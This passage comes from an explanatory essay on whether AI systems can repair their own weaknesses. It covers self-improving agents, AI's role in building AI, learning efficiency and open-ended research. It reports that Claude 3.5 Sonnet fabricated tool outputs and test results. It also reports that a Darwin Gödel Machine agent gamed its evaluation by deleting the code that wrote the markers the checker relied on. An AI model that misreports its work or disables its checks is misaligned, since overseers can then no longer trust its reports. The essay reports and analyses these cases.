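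The language model's weights never changed, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone was no better at programming after 80 rounds. The changes to its program compensated for the model's weaknesses rather than repairing them, but they did repair the agent, if the agent is counted as the model and program together. The system could in principle rewrite a training program and produce a new model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because of the cost. Even without that step, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

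### What came next?

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself, but a good programmer may not be a good inventor of tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead estimates how productive an agent's whole clade will be (in biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). Suppose one agent scores 40% and its best descendant 42%, while another scores 35% and its best descendant 50%. The second agent seems a better starting point for further improvement, even though the first is the better programmer.

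Another system in the survey, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its scaffolding, mainly its tools, while working on a problem. This avoids a long search in advance, but the agent has to detect during the task that it needs a different tool.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system whose agents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The paper reports that this led to gains in several domains. Such breadth matters for the repair claim because a system that improves only at programming may keep all its other weaknesses.

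### The score has to measure the right thing

All these systems need a way to tell a repair from a change that makes things worse. SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage, and the Darwin Gödel Machine needs programming tasks with automatic tests. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. This would work for facts the model can already understand. It would be harder for an ability the model lacks, since the model might write bad questions or mark the answers wrongly.

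Some training methods have a model answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, training on the most common answer will make it more accurate. If it is right only 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the same method will teach it the mistake. Without an outside check, this method can strengthen what a model is already good at but may entrench its weaknesses.

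A system may also raise its score without fixing the problem. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine on a different weakness. After a very long input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, but all the results were made up.

To detect invented tool use, the scaffolding placed special markers in the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, it must have been imitating a tool. An agent could earn up to two points, the first for not imitating tools and the second for using real tools every time. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by detecting and removing invented tool use. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had deleted the code that wrote the markers. The model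 could still make up results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

The instructions had told the agents not to change the markers, and Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from them. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the program.

A longer search makes the problem worse if the system chooses the highest score. Suppose real repairs never score above 1.67, and each new agent has a 1% chance of finding a trick that scores 2.0. The chance that the top-scoring agent uses the trick is 10% after ten agents and 78% after 150. A second test that the system can't affect would help, as would having a person read the changes.

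Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe a case in which people reviewed a model's changes in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model worked for 11 hours on software that developers use to build AI agents. The software has nearly 17,000 automatic tests, but the engineers still rejected four of the model's optimisations. They accepted two, which cut the time the software takes to prepare a long session by about 40%.

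Judgement and taste are even harder to score. Claude Fable 5.2 could not have fixed its joyless course website without Mollick's complaint, because it could not recognise that the website was joyless.

### AI systems that work on their successors

The most thorough way for an AI system to repair its weaknesses is to design and train a new model without them. AI already does part of this work. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the share of Google's new code that AI generates rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the code.

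Writing code faster doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. In 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*, an employee says that with code now easy to produce, "everything else has become the bottleneck", including testing and human review. Suppose a change used to take five hours to write and five to review and test. If AI writes it instantly, but review and testing now take seven hours because nobody on the team knows the code, the work goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

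Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that the company's AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

The following month, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term usually means that each gain makes the system better at producing further gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes a looser process in which AI helps researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not say that this process could run without people.

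Both accounts could be true. AI might do a major part of the work while total progress stays on its old trend, for example if each advance now takes more work than the last. The reports also cover different periods. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, most of them after the safety report. But four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, because a company can release several versions of one advance. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of how much slower the work would have been without AI.

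Google and other laboratories are difficult to compare using their own statements. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, note that several leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers. AI can already do much of the programming, create training data, and improve a system when someone has specified what to measure. Epoch AI tested whether it could also make a discovery of its own by asking recent leading models to find a better training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a technique that human researchers had published but the models had never seen.

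The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best result achieved only 15% of the technique's improvement. If the technique raised a score by 20 points, for example, the agents' best result would raise it by three. The agents therefore fell far short of people at inventing a method of self-repair. But this was an early test that used a single technique as the standard, and an agent that failed to match it might still find a different one.

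Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see only a more advanced version of the software tools that researchers have always used. The Epoch result fits either view, because a tool that does most of the routine work may or may not soon learn to do the rest.

### Are the weak abilities rising too?

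SEAL improved a small Llama model at something it was bad at. The model went from solving no puzzles to finding a successful way to train itself in most attempts, though people had chosen puzzles within its reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine mostly got better at programming, which was the skill being tested and also the skill it used to improve itself. It also tried to stop Claude from inventing results, which is a real weakness, and the best agent that didn't cheat made substantial progress.

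The evidence from commercial models is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the Google model of that name a score of 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash range. It attributes the gain to better performance as an agent and fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Google's models have therefore improved on a long-standing weakness, but AI's contribution to that improvement is unknown.

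In the experiments that clearly show a system improving itself, people chose the weakness and supplied the test. A stricter experiment would measure a system's whole cognitive profile, let the system choose what to repair, and then measure the profile again with tests it had never seen. The second measurement would show whether fixing one weakness had created another. The published scores for the Darwin Gödel Machine can't show this, because its main runs measured only programming.

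## Could some weaknesses be permanent?

Even a system that could choose its own repairs and test them properly might have weaknesses that no repair could reach. Whether current AI has any depends partly on what "permanent" means, and it can mean three quite different things:

- A limit on all minds. No mind can call fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run.
- A limit on present methods. Systems built and trained as they are today would always do badly, but a different kind of system might not.
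- A difference that nobody has reason to remove. A satnav can't discuss the scenery, and few drivers would pay extra for one that could.

Bostrom wrote that machines *could* overcome their early weaknesses, so only a limit that applies to all machines but not to people would refute him. By a weakness he means something that people do better than machines, and a limit on all minds would hold people back too.

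Machines might still always have some weaknesses, for either of two reasons. Brains might be able to do something that no machine can, though that would mean whole brain emulation is impossible or leaves something out. Or strengths might trade off against each other, so that a machine could overcome any one weakness but never all of them at once.

### No free lunch

The mathematician David Wolpert proved a famous result about such trade-offs in 1996, the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there is a finite set of possible inputs, and the right answer for each is one of *k* labels. A learner sees the right labels for some inputs and has to predict the rest. Let *A*(*L*, *f*) be the accuracy of learner *L* on the inputs it hasn't seen, when *f* is the true rule linking inputs to labels. Then for every learner

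(1/|*F*|) Σ *A*(*L*, *f*) = 1/*k*

where *F* is the set of all possible rules, |*F*| is the number of them, and the sum runs over them all. Averaged over every possible rule, with each counting equally, no learner does better than random guessing.

Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day. Two learners see its state on Monday and Tuesday, then predict Wednesday's. Copier predicts that the lamp will stay as it was on Tuesday, and Contrarian predicts that it will change. The table shows which learner is right in each of the eight possible patterns.

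| Monday, Tuesday | If Wednesday is on | If Wednesday is off |
|---|---|---|
| On, on | Copier | Contrarian |
| On, off | Contrarian | Copier |
| Off, on | Copier | Contrarian |
| Off, off | Contrarian | Copier |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, as is any other method of predicting. A machine that beats people at some prediction tasks must therefore do worse than them at others.

This result depends on counting every rule equally, so it doesn't prove that machines will always have weaknesses. Real lamps usually stay as they are from one day to the next. If this one does so 90% of the time, Copier will be right 90% of the time and Contrarian 10%.

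Almost all the rules in the average have no pattern to find. With two labels, fewer than one rule in a thousand can be written as a program more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of all the answers. People have no skill at the patternless rules either. A machine could therefore be better than us at every task in our world and do worse only on patternless rules, where its guesses would be less lucky than ours.

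Some trade-offs are more ordinary and come from limited resources. A network of fixed size can't store everything, and training it on new material can damage old skills. But engineers can enlarge a network or combine several. A machine could contain both Copier and Contrarian and use whichever had predicted better so far. It would need more memory and a little time to learn which to trust, but neither requirement looks like a permanent obstacle.

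### How much data does a mind need?

The other arguments mostly concern present methods. Sutskever said in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025, that models generalise much worse than people. One of his examples was a model that introduces a second bug when a user asks it to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that companies design training tasks with the public tests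 in mind, which would raise test scores more than real ability.

Language models train on far more words than a child hears. A child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, more than 2,000 times as many. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times the child's total when converted to words. The comparison is unfair because a model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of chemistry from its text, while a child also learns from seeing, touching and being corrected.

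Language models may not need all the text they are trained on. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words. The first year's winning design did better on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and language comprehension, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn law or medicine from so little text.

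Togelius (2026) recalls in *Complementary Intelligence* that DeepMind's early game-playing networks practised each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days, while a person can usually learn one in less than an hour. That is roughly 900 times as much practice. Even after this training, changing the colours on the screen could leave a network unable to play. People, however, start with experience of other games and of much else.

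Evolution might explain our advantage in learning. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are far too recent. Since people learn these newer skills efficiently too, he infers that they have a better way of learning.

This inference is weaker than it looks. Togelius argues that people seem generally intelligent because they have built a world to suit their own abilities. Mathematical notation and programming languages are part of that world. People designed them, and teachers have spent generations finding out how to explain them, so we should expect people to learn them fairly quickly.

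Newer models also learn some things quickly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, usually needed fewer moves than people in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its training must have taken vastly more data than a childhood provides, but once trained, it could work out an unfamiliar game from a few attempts. It still can't keep the skill in its weights afterwards.

Sutskever doesn't think models' poor generalisation is permanent. He calls the way people learn "a proof that it can be done", and says he has ideas about the underlying principle that he can't discuss publicly. His one reservation is that human neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make the problem harder. He also predicted that making models 100 times larger would not transform them. If he is right, poor generalisation is a limit of present methods, and overcoming it will take a new idea.

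### Does understanding need a body?

Mitchell has a different reason to doubt that present methods are enough. In The Yale Review, she argues that a language model passively predicts tokens, while people are curious and actively seek information by intervening in the world to see what happens. People also have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do. She quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long the training lasted.

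Acting can teach things that watching can't. Someone who only watches a barometer will learn that its needle falls before a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down will also learn that the needle doesn't cause storms. But people write down the results of their experiments, and a model can learn from those. Mitchell accepts that language captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds, but she thinks models' bizarre errors show that whatever picture of the world they have formed is unlike ours.

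Sutskever offers some support for the idea that drives matter. He remembers reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions work like what AI researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once something has gone wrong, without waiting for the end of the game. Much of today's reinforcement learning gives a model no score until it has finished a task, so it learns slowly from long ones.

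If that is what emotions contribute, engineers can try to build it. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, though he thinks models could learn all the same things without them, only more slowly.

The argument about bodies is also aimed at systems trained on language alone, but the leading systems are now trained on images too. Reinforcement learning also lets them act and learn from the outcome, though usually inside a computer. AI systems can be given robot bodies, but Figure's household robots still owed much of their success to data on human behaviour.

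Mitchell may be right that understanding in the full human sense requires a creature that cares what happens to it. Togelius notes that cognitive scientists disagree about how much thinking depends on the body. But nobody has identified a task that a machine without our kind of body must clearly stay bad at, so neither point shows that early weaknesses can't be overcome. Some differences might also remain because developers had no reason to remove them. For example, they might choose not to give a machine hunger or a fear of death even if they could.

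### Cognitive dark matter

Text records what people did and said, but much less of how they decided to do it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, use this to explain why some abilities lag behind. Astronomers infer that dark matter exists from its effects on galaxies, although they can't see it. Similarly, some mental functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so they rarely appear in training data. The paper lists six:

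- metacognition, which includes knowing what you can do and noticing when a task is going badly
- cognitive flexibility, such as dropping a strategy that has stopped working
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a possible new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and pieces, but the positions they set up were most often impossible. In separate sessions, Claude Code kept repeating its mistakes even after receiving feedback on them. It could have checked each position with a chess library it had already loaded. A novice programmer might have struggled to write the code, but would at least have checked that the puzzles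 worked.

They also looked at how success falls as tasks get longer. They describe it with the formula

*S*(*t*) = 0.8^((*t*/*t*₈₀)^*k*)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *t*₈₀ is the length at which the solver succeeds 80% of the time. If mistakes are equally likely at every moment and the solver never recovers from one, *k* is 1. A smaller *k* means that success falls more slowly. Here are the results for three solvers that each complete 80% of one-hour tasks.

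| Solver | *k* | Success on ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never recovers from mistakes | 1 | 11% |
| Typical model since GPT-4 | 0.68 | 34% |
| People | 0.36 | 60% |

Mineault and colleagues attribute people's advantage to abilities that help them recover from mistakes, such as metacognition. The value of *k* has hardly changed since GPT-4, so this weakness seems to have persisted even as models improved.

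But the models have improved so much in other ways that their poor recovery from mistakes may not matter. GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person four minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos did so on tasks that take 16 hours, which is 240 times as long. The people in the comparison data succeeded half the time on tasks of about 90 minutes. If both curves kept their shape, people would overtake Mythos only once tasks took about 230 hours, when both would fail nearly 99% of the time. This extrapolation goes far beyond the measurements, but it shows how a machine can compensate for poor recovery by making fewer mistakes.

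Mineault and colleagues propose to train AI on the thinking behind human behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. They want three kinds of data. Researchers could fit psychologists' models to data from very large behavioural experiments to estimate what people were thinking at each step. Eye-tracking, mouse-tracking and recordings of people thinking aloud would reveal more of the process directly. Brain recordings made during the same tasks would be more direct still, but existing large collections of brain scans mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. They suggest a first milestone of about 500 hours of well-labelled data, enough to test the idea before anyone pays for much more.

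They also propose new tests. The launch documents for three leading models of late 2025 together named 37 benchmarks, very few of which measured abilities on the list. One clear exception was ARC-AGI-2, which requires cognitive flexibility.

ARC-AGI-2 is also the best evidence against any claim that such weaknesses will last. Competitors had largely solved it by 2026 without using brain recordings. Ordinary methods were therefore enough to do well on a test of one of the six abilities, though doing well on grid puzzles may not make a model flexible in general. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI research may solve the problem before neuroscience can have much effect, but write that the data would still be valuable for understanding people.

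### Open-ended work

The gap between tasks that software can score and tasks that need judgement may be widening. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it "a growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but doubt that its success on checkable tasks shows how close it is to automating AI research.

Part of their evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The answers weren't online for the agents to look up. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and further credit for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then assessed the results as they would conference submissions.

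The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers got overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those of the human researchers. Within ten hours, they abandoned their most ambitious aims because of results from small or artificial datasets. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

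The agents also used other AI tools to review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the other tools' reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Mollick's model could fix its website once somebody pointed out the fault, but these agents couldn't fix many of their faults even after reviews had identified them.

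Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. Tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, are further evidence of such weaknesses. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations that METR's staff didn't consider useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

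AI agents can sometimes complete long, untidy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes one that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed a person's help once, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. But the aim was clear from the start, and the agent didn't have to decide what was worth making.

The writer Benjamin Todd thinks that many people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, December 2026) collects evidence of rapid improvement at tasks that are hard to check. One benchmark compares the scores that models and experts give to over a thousand conceptual arguments. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March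 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but estimates that hard-to-check tasks are only a couple of years behind.

Todd's view is compatible with a growing gap. If success at open-ended tasks followed exactly the same S-shaped curve as success at checkable ones, but two years later, the gap between them would grow at first and then close.

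| Year | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 5 | 95% | 73% | 22 |
| 7 | 99% | 95% | 4 |

The gap between scores on checkable tasks and open-ended work grows for the first three years. It closes later only because scores on checkable tasks can't go above 100%. A permanent gap would look much the same at the start, so a widening gap is poor evidence that the weakness is either permanent or temporary. We can tell the two apart by checking whether scores on open-ended work level off. In Todd's examples, they haven't yet.

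His reasons for expecting the gap to close are less certain. He argues that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so existing training should work on hard-to-check tasks too, but more slowly. But more training would also reinforce any error that human judges make consistently. He also suggests that AI could discover a much more efficient way of learning, since software can probably check whether a new algorithm works. When Epoch AI gave agents a similar task, the agents did far worse than people.

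### Differences that nobody removes

Griffiths argued in The Guardian in May 2026 that AI will stay better than people in some ways and worse in others. His earlier work gives one reason to expect this. People's abilities are largely means of coping with little time, a single brain and no way to copy its contents, so a machine without these limits doesn't need the same abilities.

However, machines may be able to acquire abilities they don't need, and developers often want them to have those abilities. A company may have only 50 examples of how it likes its contracts written, so it will pay for an AI system that can learn from 50 examples. Griffiths himself co-wrote *Cognitive Dark Matter*, which aims to reduce some of these differences.

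Togelius goes further and hopes the differences will last. He pictures each kind of intelligence as an arrow with a length and a direction. In his view, machines surpassed people long ago at calculation, factual recall and much else, but they will never surpass human intelligence as a whole because their arrows will always point in a different direction from ours.

A machine can overcome its weaknesses relative to people without becoming less lopsided. Suppose people score 30 for arithmetic and 30 for tact, while a machine scores 120 and 20. Doubling the machine's scores to 240 and 40 keeps the ratio between them the same, but the machine now beats people at both. Doubling would not help a machine that scored zero for tact. Togelius thinks continual learning is a weakness of this second kind. He expects researchers to be able to solve it, but only with something quite different from today's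 language models.

He would rather researchers built abilities that people lack, such as making sense of reflected Wi-Fi signals, than try to fully imitate human intelligence. He suggests that full imitation might even be immoral, because people want to matter. But he also observes that many researchers are working on continual learning because language models lack it. Companies have a reason to pay for this work, since an assistant that remembers its customers is worth more than one that forgets them.

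The differences most likely to last are therefore those that do little harm or that people prefer. A care home might want a robot that never loses its temper, even if a carer who sometimes does would understand the residents better. If the owners later decided they wanted that understanding, they could ask for it, and providing it would be an ordinary engineering problem.
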